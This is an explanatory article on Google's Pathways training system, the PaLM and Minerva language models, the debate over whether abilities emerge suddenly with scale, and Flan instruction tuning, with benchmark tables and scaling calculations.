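# Google Research's Pathways, PaLM and Flan-PaLM language models

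## The Pathways plan and the Pathways system, 2021 to 2022

Pathways is software that Google built for training machine-learning models on thousands of chips at once. Google Research used it to train PaLM (Pathways Language Model), a large language model announced in April 2022. Later that year, Google Research trained PaLM further on tasks phrased as instructions and published the result as Flan-PaLM. PaLM 2 followed in May 2023, and Gemini began to replace it at the end of that year. Google had already used the name "Pathways" for a research plan in October 2021, a little before the software existed, and the name still refers to both.

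A language model is a program that predicts text. It reads and writes tokens, pieces of text that are often parts of words, and at each point it computes how likely every possible next token is. These predictions depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts to make the predictions fit the training text better. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a sparse model sends each token to only a few specialised groups of parameters. Nearly all large language models, dense or sparse, are Transformers, a layered network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

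A trained model can often pick up a task from its input alone. To sort reviews into good and bad, for example, a user can enter a few correctly labeled reviews followed by an unlabeled one, and the model continues the pattern. This is called few-shot prompting, or zero-shot prompting if the prompt contains no examples, and it doesn't change the model. OpenAI's GPT-3 made few-shot prompting well known in 2020.

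Google trains its models on chips it designs itself, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Each group of four or eight chips plugs into an ordinary computer, called the host. A TPU pod is a large group of these chips on a dedicated network, which lets them exchange results without going through the hosts. Pods are connected to each other only by the data centre's slower network.

By the end of 2021, Google Research had several lines of language models. T5 was a family of dense models that treated every language task as turning input text into output text. LaMDA, announced in May, was designed for conversation, and GLaM, a sparse model, followed in December. DeepMind, also owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was still a separate unit and had its own language models.

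### One model for many tasks

Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, set out the plan in the blog post *Introducing Pathways* on 28 October 2021. He wrote that most models learned one task from scratch, so Google ended up with thousands of models for thousands of tasks. Dean wanted a single model that could do "thousands or millions of things" and reuse what it had learned. For instance, learning to read the height of land from aerial images should help the model learn to predict how flood water will flow across it. He also wanted the model to handle text, images and sound together, so that the written word "leopard", the spoken word and a video of a leopard running would all produce the same internal response.

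It should also be sparse. Dean pointed to GShard and Switch Transformer, two very large sparse models from Google, which used less than a tenth of the energy expected of dense models of similar size and were just as accurate. That comparison favors sparse models, because size here means parameter count, and a sparse model doesn't use most of its parameters on any given token.

The post describes no finished model and no experiment with one. Dean called Pathways both "a new way of thinking about AI" and an "architecture", a word that normally means the design of a particular network. 9to5Google used "architecture" in its headline, *Google announces next-gen ‘Pathways’ AI architecture* (2021). Five months later Google published *Pathways* (Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022), a paper Dean co-wrote, which described something narrower and more concrete, a system for running training jobs.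 Its designers wanted it to support research into the kind of model Dean had in mind without slowing the training of existing kinds of model.

### Why a job could not leave its pod

Most large training jobs at the time used a design called "single program, multiple data". Every host ran an identical copy of the program and started work on its own chips over a fast local connection. The hosts synchronized only at fixed points, where all the chips combined their results, for example by summing a number across all the chips and giving each chip the total. This design is fast because no host has to wait for instructions. JAX, Google's Python library for machine learning, and PyTorch both worked this way by default.

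On TPUs, however, JAX could pool results only over the pod's dedicated network, so a job could not be larger than one pod. The job also held all its chips until it finished, even when some were idle. Lockstep also works poorly for models in which different chips should do different work. In pipelining, for example, engineers split a model's layers into stages, give each stage its own chips and pass small batches from one stage to the next. In a sparse model, the text determines which chips have work to do.

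The first version of Google's TensorFlow library used an older design, in which one program, the controller, held the whole plan and sent each host its part. This design is much more flexible, but it was slow, and Barham and colleagues gave several reasons. Each order to start a computation had to cross the data-centre network, which is typically ten times slower than a host's local connection. A receiving host began its preparations only after the data had arrived, and these waits added up in a pipeline with many stages. TensorFlow also wrote out every link between every piece of a computation, and it had no central scheduler to keep different users' jobs in a consistent order.

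### How the Pathways system runs a program

The Pathways system keeps the single controller but is designed to reduce the delays. A researcher writes ordinary JAX or TensorFlow code and marks the parts that should run on TPUs. A compiler turns each part into a function whose input and output sizes are known before anything runs.

The program then asks for virtual devices, which are placeholders for chips, and can specify how the network should connect them. A central resource manager assigns the placeholders to physical chips in one or more groups that share a fast network, called "islands" in the paper. Because the user's code refers only to placeholders, the manager can in principle change the assignment without the user's help. The 2022 version did little of this. It spread work evenly and gave each virtual device its own chip, with pausing a job or moving it elsewhere left for future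 work.

Next the system needs a map of the work. In a dataflow graph the nodes are computations and the edges show which results go where. Large computations run in pieces, or shards, across many chips. Suppose computation A runs in 1,000 shards and hands its results to computation B, which also runs in 1,000. Any shard of A may hold something that any shard of B needs, so a graph that lists every piece has

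1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 nodes and 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 edges.

Just storing and sending that graph takes time. Pathways represents each whole computation as one node, so a chain from input through A and B to the result has four nodes, whether A and B have ten shards or ten thousand. The data still travel shard by shard, but each packet is labelled with its destination shard, so the graph doesn't have to specify a million connections in advance. PLAQUE, the software that carries these packets between hosts, was already used in many of Google's customer-facing services.

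The chips must also run programs in a consistent order. A TPU runs one program at a time and cannot interrupt it. If two jobs both need chips 1 and 2, and chip 1 starts one job while chip 2 starts the other, each chip waits forever for the other. Pathways therefore has one scheduler per island that puts all users' computations into a single order, so that chips working together start the same computation at the same time, which is called gang scheduling. The first version of the scheduler took work in order of arrival.

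Pathways also reduces the time chips spend waiting between steps. Suppose three computations, A, B and C, run in order on three hosts. In a sequential design, host A queues its computation and sends host B a "future", a stand-in for a result that does not exist yet. While A is running, host B sets aside memory, sends host A the address and prepares its own computation. Host C then does the same for B's result. This works well when the chips take longer to compute than the hosts take to prepare, but when the computations are short, the chips finish first and sit idle. Pathways instead uses "parallel asynchronous dispatch". When the sizes of all inputs and outputs are known at compile time, all three hosts prepare at once, and a single message describes the whole chain to the scheduler. When the size of a result depends on the data, the system goes back to the slower sequence.

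### The tests of 2022

Barham and colleagues mostly compared Pathways with JAX in its usual lockstep form on the same hardware. They began with the worst case for a central controller, repeating a trivial sum across all the chips. When the user's code requested each repetition separately, JAX was much faster, and its lead grew with the number of chips. Pathways was slower mostly because the user's program waited for the controller to confirm each call before sending the next. When the researchers packed 128 repetitions into one computation, Pathways kept up with JAX on up to about 1,000 TPU cores, the processing units inside the chips.

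They then lengthened the computation until the controller's overhead was no longer noticeable. The two systems performed equally once each computation took 2.3 milliseconds on 128 TPUs, or 35 milliseconds on 2,048 TPUs. With 16 times as many chips, computations had to be about 15 times as long, though the ratio is rough because the host machines also differed. The overhead of central control does grow with scale, and a job avoids the slowdown only if each computation is long enough to hide it.

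Real models were big enough for both systems to train them at the same speed. In tests on T5 models of four sizes, the reported speeds were identical under the two systems. The smallest model, with 270 million parameters, processed 618,000 tokens per second on 32 cores, and the largest, with 11 billion, processed 84,800 on 512 cores. Pipelining also worked. A 3-billion-parameter model on 128 cores processed 125,700 tokens per second in lockstep and 131,400 as a pipeline of 16 stages. The pipeline ran at the same speed when its stages were spread over four separate islands of 32 cores.

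In the test most informative about the old one-pod limit, Google trained models of 64 billion and 136 billion parameters, splitting each training job over two islands. Each island computed its own corrections to the parameters and sent them to the other over the data-centre network (1,030 gigabytes for the larger model). Training ran at about 97% of the speed of a single island with the same total number of chips. In another test, four users' programs took turns on the same chips in fixed shares, with almost no time lost in switching.

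All these figures come from Google's engineers on Google's hardware, and PLAQUE was closed source, so outsiders could not rerun the system as tested. The engineers had also done little about very small separate calls, arguing that real models do not make them. A larger gap is that the paper reports no test of a sparse model, the kind Dean's plan called for. It leaves to future work a clean and fast way to send each example to different parameters, which is central to sparse training. The engineers had good evidence that Pathways did not slow down conventional models, but for the models Dean planned, they had built only some of the machinery and shown that its parts ran. PaLM, which Google trained on the system, was dense and handled only text.

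### Use since 2022

Google kept using the Pathways system for later models. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on PaLM 2's successor, describes a single Python process that runs an entire training job through JAX and Pathways, with the largest model's chips spread over several data centres. Google used the same approach for its small open models. According to *Gemma* (2024), Google trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 16 pods of 256 chips each and combined the pods' results using the Pathways method.

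The single controller proved useful at larger scales for recovering from faults, which the 2022 tests had not covered. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a training run over several pods of 8,960 chips in more than one data centre, where hardware failures interrupted the work several times an hour. The software dropped the failed group of chips and continued with the rest, which cut the delay from ten minutes or more to tens of seconds. It also repeated any step with suspicious numbers, to catch chips that were miscalculating without reporting an error. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats exposed a real hardware fault. The Gemini team found both methods relatively simple to build because one program had access to the state of every chip.

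The chips spent 93.4% of that run computing. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports this as 93% "goodput", the share of effective training progress, compared with 97% on a similar measure for the first Gemini at smaller scale. The Gemini team adds that about 4.5% of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks for debugging, and without those the useful share is closer to 89%.

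In April 2025 Google Cloud first opened Pathways to outside customers. Its documentation, *Introduction to Pathways on Cloud*, still describes a central resource manager and a single client to which all the chips appear as one machine. Relying on one program can create a bottleneck, and in *Port JAX workloads to Pathways* Google Cloud advises customers with large jobs to load their training data on the TPU machines instead of passing it through the controller's host.

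Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists "JAX and ML Pathways" as the training software for a sparse model that takes in text, images, audio and video. That model is much closer to Dean's description than PaLM was. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), a model card from July, lists the same software and cites Dean's 2021 post for it, so Google's own documents still don't separate the plan from the system. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, say that JAX and Pathways can scale to more than a million TPU chips in one training cluster, but they report no training run that large.

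The trouble with small computations has also persisted. In *Local Coordination for Efficient Small-Model RL on TPUs*, a study from Meta, Chen, Rehm and colleagues (2026) timed Pathways on 128 current TPUs during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and then trains on their scores. Work on the hosts, outside the programs running on the chips, took 36% of each step for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and about 1% for a 405-billion-parameter model. The researchers then let each host manage its own share of the answer-writing but kept the training joint. The small model's steps ran 1.3 to 3.6 times as fast this way as under a Pathways set-up that they had assembled from public parts and tuned. On a set of school mathematics problems, 8 chips using this method finished a step sooner than 64 chips did under Pathways.

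## PaLM in 2022: training, results and the dispute over sudden abilities

PaLM was the first large job Google ran on the Pathways system. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) announced it in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* on Google's research blog on 4 April 2022. The model has 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. Google also trained versions with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters to see how size affected the results. All three are dense, text-only Transformers, so PaLM fulfilled only one part of Dean's plan, using a single model for many tasks.

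### Design and training

Google trained all three models on the same 780 billion tokens. That total comes from Synced's *Google Trains a 540B Parameter Language Model With Pathways, Achieving ‘Breakthrough Performance’*, a trade-press summary of the PaLM paper. The text came from web pages, books, Wikipedia, news articles, source code and social media conversations. About 22% was not in English, and 5% was code. Google's engineers also changed how PaLM splits text into tokens. The vocabulary keeps every space and line break, which matter in code, and splits each number into single digits. Narang and Chowdhery suspect the separate digits helped with arithmetic.

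Google trained the largest PaLM model on 6,144 TPU v4 chips in two pods, using the two-island arrangement that the Pathways engineers had already tried on smaller models.

Google also rearranged the inside of the Transformer. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feedforward part, which works on every token separately. Normally the feedforward part has to wait for the attention part. If x is the input to a layer, A is attention and F is feedforward, then, leaving out some rescaling,

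usual layer: output = x + A(x) + F(x + A(x))

PaLM's layer: output = x + A(x) + F(x)

In PaLM's layers, the feedforward step doesn't need the result of the attention step, so the chips can compute both at the same time. According to Synced, this makes training roughly 15% faster.

Narang and Chowdhery report a "hardware FLOPs utilization" of 57.8%, the highest to that date for a language model of this scale. This measure divides the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) the chips performed by the number they could have performed at their theoretical peak. Chips fall short of the peak mostly because they wait for data from memory or other chips. The measure includes repeated work, such as intermediate results that a chip computes twice to save memory, so the share of useful arithmetic is lower.

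### Results and chain-of-thought prompting

PaLM beat the few-shot scores of earlier large models on 28 of 29 common English tests, which included question answering and common-sense reasoning. The earlier models included GPT-3, LaMDA, GLaM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Google also tested PaLM on BIG-bench, a shared collection of more than 150 varied language tasks. On 58 of these, PaLM with five examples in the prompt averaged higher than the average person who had tried the same tasks.

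Despite that average, PaLM did no better than chance on some other BIG-bench tasks. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists more than 40 tasks, including sudoku and finding checkmate in one move, on which none of the models it examined beat chance.

Google trained PaLM further on Python code to create PaLM-Coder, which got 82.1% of the broken C programs in the DeepFix set to compile, against 71.7% for the best earlier system. Compiling is a fairly low bar, since a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. The announcement also showed PaLM explaining a new joke about a whale, after two examples in the prompt. The explanation is striking, but Google chose the example, and the post includes no success rate for jokes.

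The biggest gains came from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples in the prompt include the intermediate steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with two word problems, shortened here:

| | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Example problem | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? | The same |
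| Example answer | 11 | He had 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. |
| New problem | A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many are there now? | The same |
| Model's answer | 27 (wrong) | 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9. |

They tested PaLM this way on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt:

| PaLM version | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
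|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The method did not help the smallest model. Small models in general wrote fluent steps that made no sense. The method also did not help the largest model on one-step problems, where PaLM scored 94.1% with either prompt.

Narang and Chowdhery give PaLM's GSM8K score as 58%. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on 7,500 such problems and combined with a calculator and a verifier, a model that judges candidate answers. Children aged 9 to 12 average 60%. PaLM probably used a calculator too, because Wei, Wang and colleagues report that it scored 56.9% without one and 58.6% with one. OpenAI's Codex scored 63.1% in the same experiments. PaLM beat GPT-3 only narrowly, but more importantly, it needed eight examples, while GPT-3 had needed thousands.

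The steps might help simply by giving the model more computation before it answers. To test this, the researchers had LaMDA write a row of dots in place of the steps. Its GSM8K score was 6.4%, compared with 6.5% with a standard prompt and 14.3% with real steps. Putting the reasoning after the answer gave 6.1%. The model therefore seems to use the steps it has written to reach its answer. The researchers left open whether those steps reveal everything that went into the answer.

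These scores are now out of date. Epoch AI's *AI in math* page lists a May 2026 newsletter by Greg Burnham titled "RIP classic reasoning benchmarks". Burnham says a new test has to give up at least one of four things that GSM8K had in 2022: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who still outperform the models.

### A model too large for its data

Just before Google announced PaLM, DeepMind published a study which implied that PaLM was the wrong size. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best balance. In one of their three methods they fitted a formula for the loss L, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

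L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grow. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The budget C, counted in arithmetic operations, ties the two together:

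C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is there because training uses each parameter in about two operations per token to make a prediction and about four more to calculate the correction.

All three methods led to nearly the same advice, to increase parameters and data in equal proportion. Earlier work had recommended that a developer with ten times the computation make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind tested its rule by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same computing budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, and its score of 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was over seven points higher.

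Chinchilla had 20 tokens per parameter. PaLM had 780/540, or about 1.4. Its budget was

C ≈ 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.53 × 10^24 operations.

At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N and C = 120N², so the same budget gives

N ≈ √(2.53 × 10^24 / 120) ≈ 145 billion parameters

D = 20N ≈ 2.9 trillion tokens.

By this rule, Google could have trained a model about a quarter of the size on nearly four times as much text. The smaller model should have predicted text better and would have been far cheaper to run.

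PaLM beat Chinchilla on most tests, but it used about 4.5 times as much computation, and the margin was sometimes small. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) lists scores of 58.7% for PaLM and 54.9% for Chinchilla on the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU.

The 145-billion-parameter model is a projection, and 20 tokens per parameter is only a rule of thumb. DeepMind's formula for the loss favoured even smaller models than its other two methods did. But *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites evidence that high-quality data require fewer tokens per parameter. Even so, only a very large correction would bring the best ratio down to PaLM's 1.4.

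Later developers moved even further from PaLM's choice. Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times what the Chinchilla rule suggests, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers do this because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheap to run.

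The ratio also complicates comparisons within the PaLM family. Every size was trained on the same 780 billion tokens, so the 8-billion-parameter version had about 98 tokens per parameter, the 62-billion version had about 13, and the largest version fell furthest below the rule.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Those comparisons became evidence in an argument about whether models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. The question matters for safety because, if dangerous abilities can appear without warning, a developer could test one model, find nothing alarming, and be unprepared for what the next one can do.

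PaLM's average score over 58 BIG-bench tasks rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of its size. Synced's summary of the paper describes the same pattern, saying that going from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters typically improved performance about as much as going from 8 billion to 62 billion. But scores on some individual tasks jumped, and the summary also lists "discontinuous improvements" among the paper's main findings.

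Word in Context, a test outside BIG-bench, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing when given one example in the prompt. GPT-3's developers thought the design of the network or its training objective might be the cause. PaLM kept the same basic design, and its 540-billion-parameter version scored well above chance.

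Wei, Tay and colleagues collected many such cases. They called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Two of them sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand and listed 25 on which performance first rose above chance with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and another 42 on which it first did so with one of the PaLM models.

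Even on Wei, Tay and colleagues' account, size can't be the whole explanation. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM succeeded where GPT-3 and LaMDA had failed, although both were more than twice as large and had used more computation. The researchers suggest that better data, or details such as PaLM's single-digit tokens, may explain its success.

The main challenge came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that most of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task needs an answer of ten tokens, and five models of increasing size get 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the tokens right. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if all ten are right. If p is the chance of getting one token right, and mistakes are independent of each other, the chance of a fully correct answer is p^10:

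| Tokens right | Average wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

Each model makes one fewer mistake than the one before. But under exact match, the first three appear unable to do the task, and then the score rises sharply. On a 100-question test, the first two models' scores would be hard to distinguish from zero.

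Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, the jump became a smooth rise. When they kept exact match and added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-bench, over 92% of the cases that earlier researchers had labelled emergent used exact match or multiple-choice grading, neither of which gives partial credit. LaMDA's jumps under multiple-choice grading disappeared when the researchers scored the probabilities the model gave to each option.

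This is strong evidence about arithmetic but weaker evidence about PaLM, because Google had not made PaLM's outputs public and Schaeffer and colleagues could not rescore them. Nobody has shown by rescoring outputs that the 42 PaLM tasks improved smoothly.

Wei, Tay and colleagues had noticed part of the problem. On six tasks, LaMDA's predictions of the right answer were already improving at sizes where its score was still no better than chance. They doubted that scoring fully explained the sudden jumps, because three tasks still showed a jump under scores that give partial credit. But Schaeffer and colleagues say at least one common partial-credit score, a variant of ROUGE, can also distort a smooth trend.

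Later replies looked for jumps that would remain however the answers were scored. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tracked models' performance on MMLU and a similar test called C-Eval during training. Performance started to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level, whether measured by accuracy or by two continuous scores. This supports a real threshold, but in loss rather than model size. Since loss falls fairly predictably with computation, a developer who knew the threshold for a task could estimate when a model would reach it, but the threshold is hard to know before any model has crossed it.

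*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a clearer case, an artificial retrieval task that a Transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers. So at least some sharp limits are real. The three PaLM models had 32, 64 and 118 layers, so a limit of this kind may have affected some of their tasks, but nobody has shown that it caused a particular jump in performance.

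Researchers still disagree, partly over what "emergent" means. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears abruptly under one score but gradually under a finer one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that scores can mislead, but still reports abrupt changes in continuous measurements taken inside the models.

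Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right about many of the best-known examples. That is only partly reassuring, because an all-or-nothing score is often what matters in practice. For example, a computer program with one wrong token may not run. A developer who tracks only successes can still be surprised by a jump in the score, even if the model improved gradually.

### Minerva and the missed forecasts

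PaLM also figured in a forecasting failure that was largely unrelated to sudden jumps. Jacob Steinhardt's research group had created MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems. In August 2021 the group set up a contest on the platform Hypermind in which professional forecasters predicted the best MATH score in each of the next four years. The record at the time was 6.9%. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the forecasters had predicted 12.7% for 30 June 2022, and that the actual best score was 50.3%.

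The forecasters had considered a score as high as 50.3% very unlikely. Steinhardt had been surprised in 2021 that they expected more than 50% even by 2025. The score was around the 75th percentile of a forecast for 2026 by a separate team, which Steinhardt had paid about $2,500. Forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, predicting 57.1% when the actual score was about 68%, but they overestimated progress on resisting deliberately altered images. Steinhardt adds in *AI forecasting two years in* that the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

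The 50.3% came from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google published on the date the forecasts were for. Lewkowycz and colleagues trained the PaLM models further on scientific preprints and web pages with mathematical notation. Minerva wrote out its steps, and to get the record score, the researchers had it answer each question 64 times and took the most common final answer. This works because there are many more ways to get a problem wrong than right, so wrong answers are less likely to match.

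| Parameters | PaLM on MATH | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The two smaller models had 256 tries per question. Lewkowycz and colleagues looked for signs that Minerva had memorized the test. They compared some of the questions with the closest matches in the mathematical web pages it was trained on and found none of them there. Changing the wording or numbers in 20 problems also made no clear difference. In a sample of answers from the 62-billion-parameter version, about 8% of those with the right result had faulty reasoning.

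Plain PaLM scored 8.8%, less than the forecasters had predicted for the best system. The scores don't jump suddenly with model size in any of the columns, either. Most of the surprise came from the extra training on mathematics and from taking a vote over many answers. A forecaster who extrapolated scores from model size would have missed both.

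## Flan instruction tuning, 2021 to 2023

Minerva was made by training PaLM further on one subject. Google Research had also been working since 2021 on instruction tuning, a more general kind of further training that uses many tasks phrased as instructions so that the model can follow new ones.

Without instruction tuning, users have to phrase a task as an unfinished passage for the model to complete. *Introducing FLAN* (Bosma and Wei, 2021) gives the example of classifying a film review. The user writes 'The review "best RomCom since Pretty Woman" is', and the model adds "positive" or "negative". This works for some tasks but not others, and few people would think of writing that way. After instruction tuning, the user can ask the model to classify the review.

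### How FLAN worked

FLAN, short for Finetuned Language Net, was Google's first instruction-tuned model. Writing a large set of instructions from scratch would have been expensive, so Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, reused 62 public datasets. They grouped them into 12 clusters by task type, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. Up to three of these reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of classifying the sentiment of one.

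A translation dataset might pair "The dog runs." with "Le chien court." A template turns the pair into a training example:

Input: Please translate this sentence to French: "The dog runs."

Target: Le chien court.

Training then makes the target more probable after that input. If a task has a fixed set of answers, the template also lists them. Without this list, the model may spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes", and "no" can end up more probable than any one of them.

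The researchers started with a 137-billion-parameter version of LaMDA that had not yet been trained for conversation. They used at most 30,000 examples from each dataset so that the largest datasets would not dominate, and the tuning took about 60 hours on 128 TPU cores.

Google's researchers wanted to know whether FLAN could do kinds of task it had not been tuned on. When they tested it on a dataset, they left that dataset's whole task cluster out of the tuning, because tuning on one question-answering dataset helps with another. For natural language inference, they also left out the paraphrase datasets because the two tasks are so similar. They tuned a separate model for each cluster they tested, so FLAN's published scores come from several models.

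### What made FLAN better

FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in its prompt. On 10 datasets, FLAN without examples also beat GPT-3 with them. These counts use whichever template did best on a separate set of development questions, so a user with a single instruction of their own would probably get slightly worse results.

Instruction tuning helped least on tasks that were already written as sentences to finish. FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven such tasks, which tested common sense and working out what pronouns refer to. Ordinary training already teaches a model to finish sentences, so an instruction adds almost nothing.

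Wei, Bosma and colleagues also tested where the gains came from. They set aside three task clusters and tuned models on one to seven of the others. The average score on the unseen tasks rose with nearly every added cluster and was still rising at seven. In another experiment, they removed the instructions and gave the model either the input alone or the input preceded by the dataset's name. Both versions did substantially worse on unseen tasks, so training on many tasks doesn't account for the whole effect, and the model also has to learn how instructions relate to what it should do.

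Instruction tuning improved the 68-billion and 137-billion-parameter models on unseen tasks but made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse. The researchers suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks used up a small model's capacity. Later results make that doubtful, since Google's next version of the method improved much smaller models while training them on far more tasks.

### Flan-PaLM and the Flan Collection

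That version, called Flan, appeared in October 2022. *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (Wei and Tay, 2022) describes how Google used it to turn PaLM into Flan-PaLM. The number of tasks rose from 62 to more than 1,800. Some training prompts included solved examples, and some answers included written-out reasoning. For the largest PaLM, this additional training took only 0.2% of the computation used in the original training.

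Flan-PaLM scored 75.2% on MMLU with five examples in the prompt, according to the paper's abstract as quoted in Hugging Face's *Model Card for FLAN-T5 XXL*. That was nearly eight points above Chinchilla's score. Google also made U-PaLM by giving PaLM a short extra training stage called UL2R, which trains the model to fill in missing passages as well as continue text. This stage added 0.16% to the computation, according to Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*. Applying UL2R partway through PaLM's training produced a model that matched the finished PaLM with about half the computation. U-PaLM with Flan tuning reached 75.4% on MMLU.

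The Decoder's *Fine-tuning with instructions*, a press summary of the paper, reports that Flan-PaLM's performance had improved greatly by 282 fine-tuning tasks and changed little between 282 and 1,836. Only nine of the datasets contained written-out reasoning, but they were enough for Flan-PaLM to reason step by step when asked, without being shown a solved example. Human testers preferred Flan-PaLM to plain PaLM nearly 80% of the time.

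Google examined instruction tuning more closely on the smaller T5 models. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found that each doubling of the number of training tasks raised scores on unseen tasks by about the same amount. The flattening in Flan-PaLM roughly fits this pattern, since going from one task to 282 takes about eight doublings, while going from 282 to 1,836 takes fewer than three.

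They then removed one ingredient at a time from the training of a 3-billion-parameter T5 and measured the effect on MMLU:

| Training data | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Full Flan method | 50.3% | 52.4% |
| Without written-out reasoning | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| Without prompts containing examples | 47.3% | 38.7% |
| Without balancing the sources | 45.4% | 45.8% |
| Without reversed tasks | 41.7% | 41.2% |
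| The 2021 FLAN data instead | 41.4% | 34.8% |

A reversed task gives the model an answer and asks for the question. Without these tasks, the zero-shot score fell almost to the level reached with the 2021 data, even though more than a thousand other tasks remained. Balancing means deciding how often to draw from each source during training, since a huge source can otherwise crowd out more useful ones. The researchers left out one source at a time to see which mattered, then set the final weights partly by intuition.

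Longpre and colleagues had expected that training on prompts with examples (few-shot) would make the model worse at handling prompts without them (zero-shot). Instead, making as little as 5% of the training prompts few-shot clearly improved zero-shot scores. Longpre and colleagues overstate the benefit a little when they say that mixing the two kinds of prompt improves performance in every setting. In their own results, the model trained without few-shot prompts did slightly better on zero-shot BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks (27.6% against 26.2%), and on zero-shot reasoning tasks.

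Google released the tuned T5 models, called Flan-T5, under a licence that allows commercial use. Longpre and Roberts (2023) announced the release of the tasks, templates and methods in a blog post also titled *The Flan Collection*. Google kept PaLM and Flan-PaLM closed, so outsiders could study the tuning data on other models but could not check Google's results on PaLM. According to the Flan-T5 model card, the tuning data had not been filtered for explicit content or assessed for bias, and the model had not been tested in real applications.

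### Following instructions and training on human preferences

Researchers often describe instruction tuning as a way to align a model, meaning to make it act as people intend. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes in those intentions both explicit instructions and unstated expectations, such as telling the truth and avoiding harm. Flan trains models only to follow the explicit instructions.

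OpenAI's alternative in that paper, InstructGPT, used people's judgments. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on these answers. This step was much like Flan with different data. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. While a Flan model learns to reproduce the answer in a dataset, InstructGPT could also learn from requests with no single right answer, such as a request for a story, as long as people could say which answer they preferred.

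Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 tuned on the 2021 FLAN data 78% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues point out that academic datasets favor tasks that a computer can grade. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of OpenAI customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison favored InstructGPT because the prompts came from OpenAI's own service, and InstructGPT had been trained on similar prompts and the same team's preferences.

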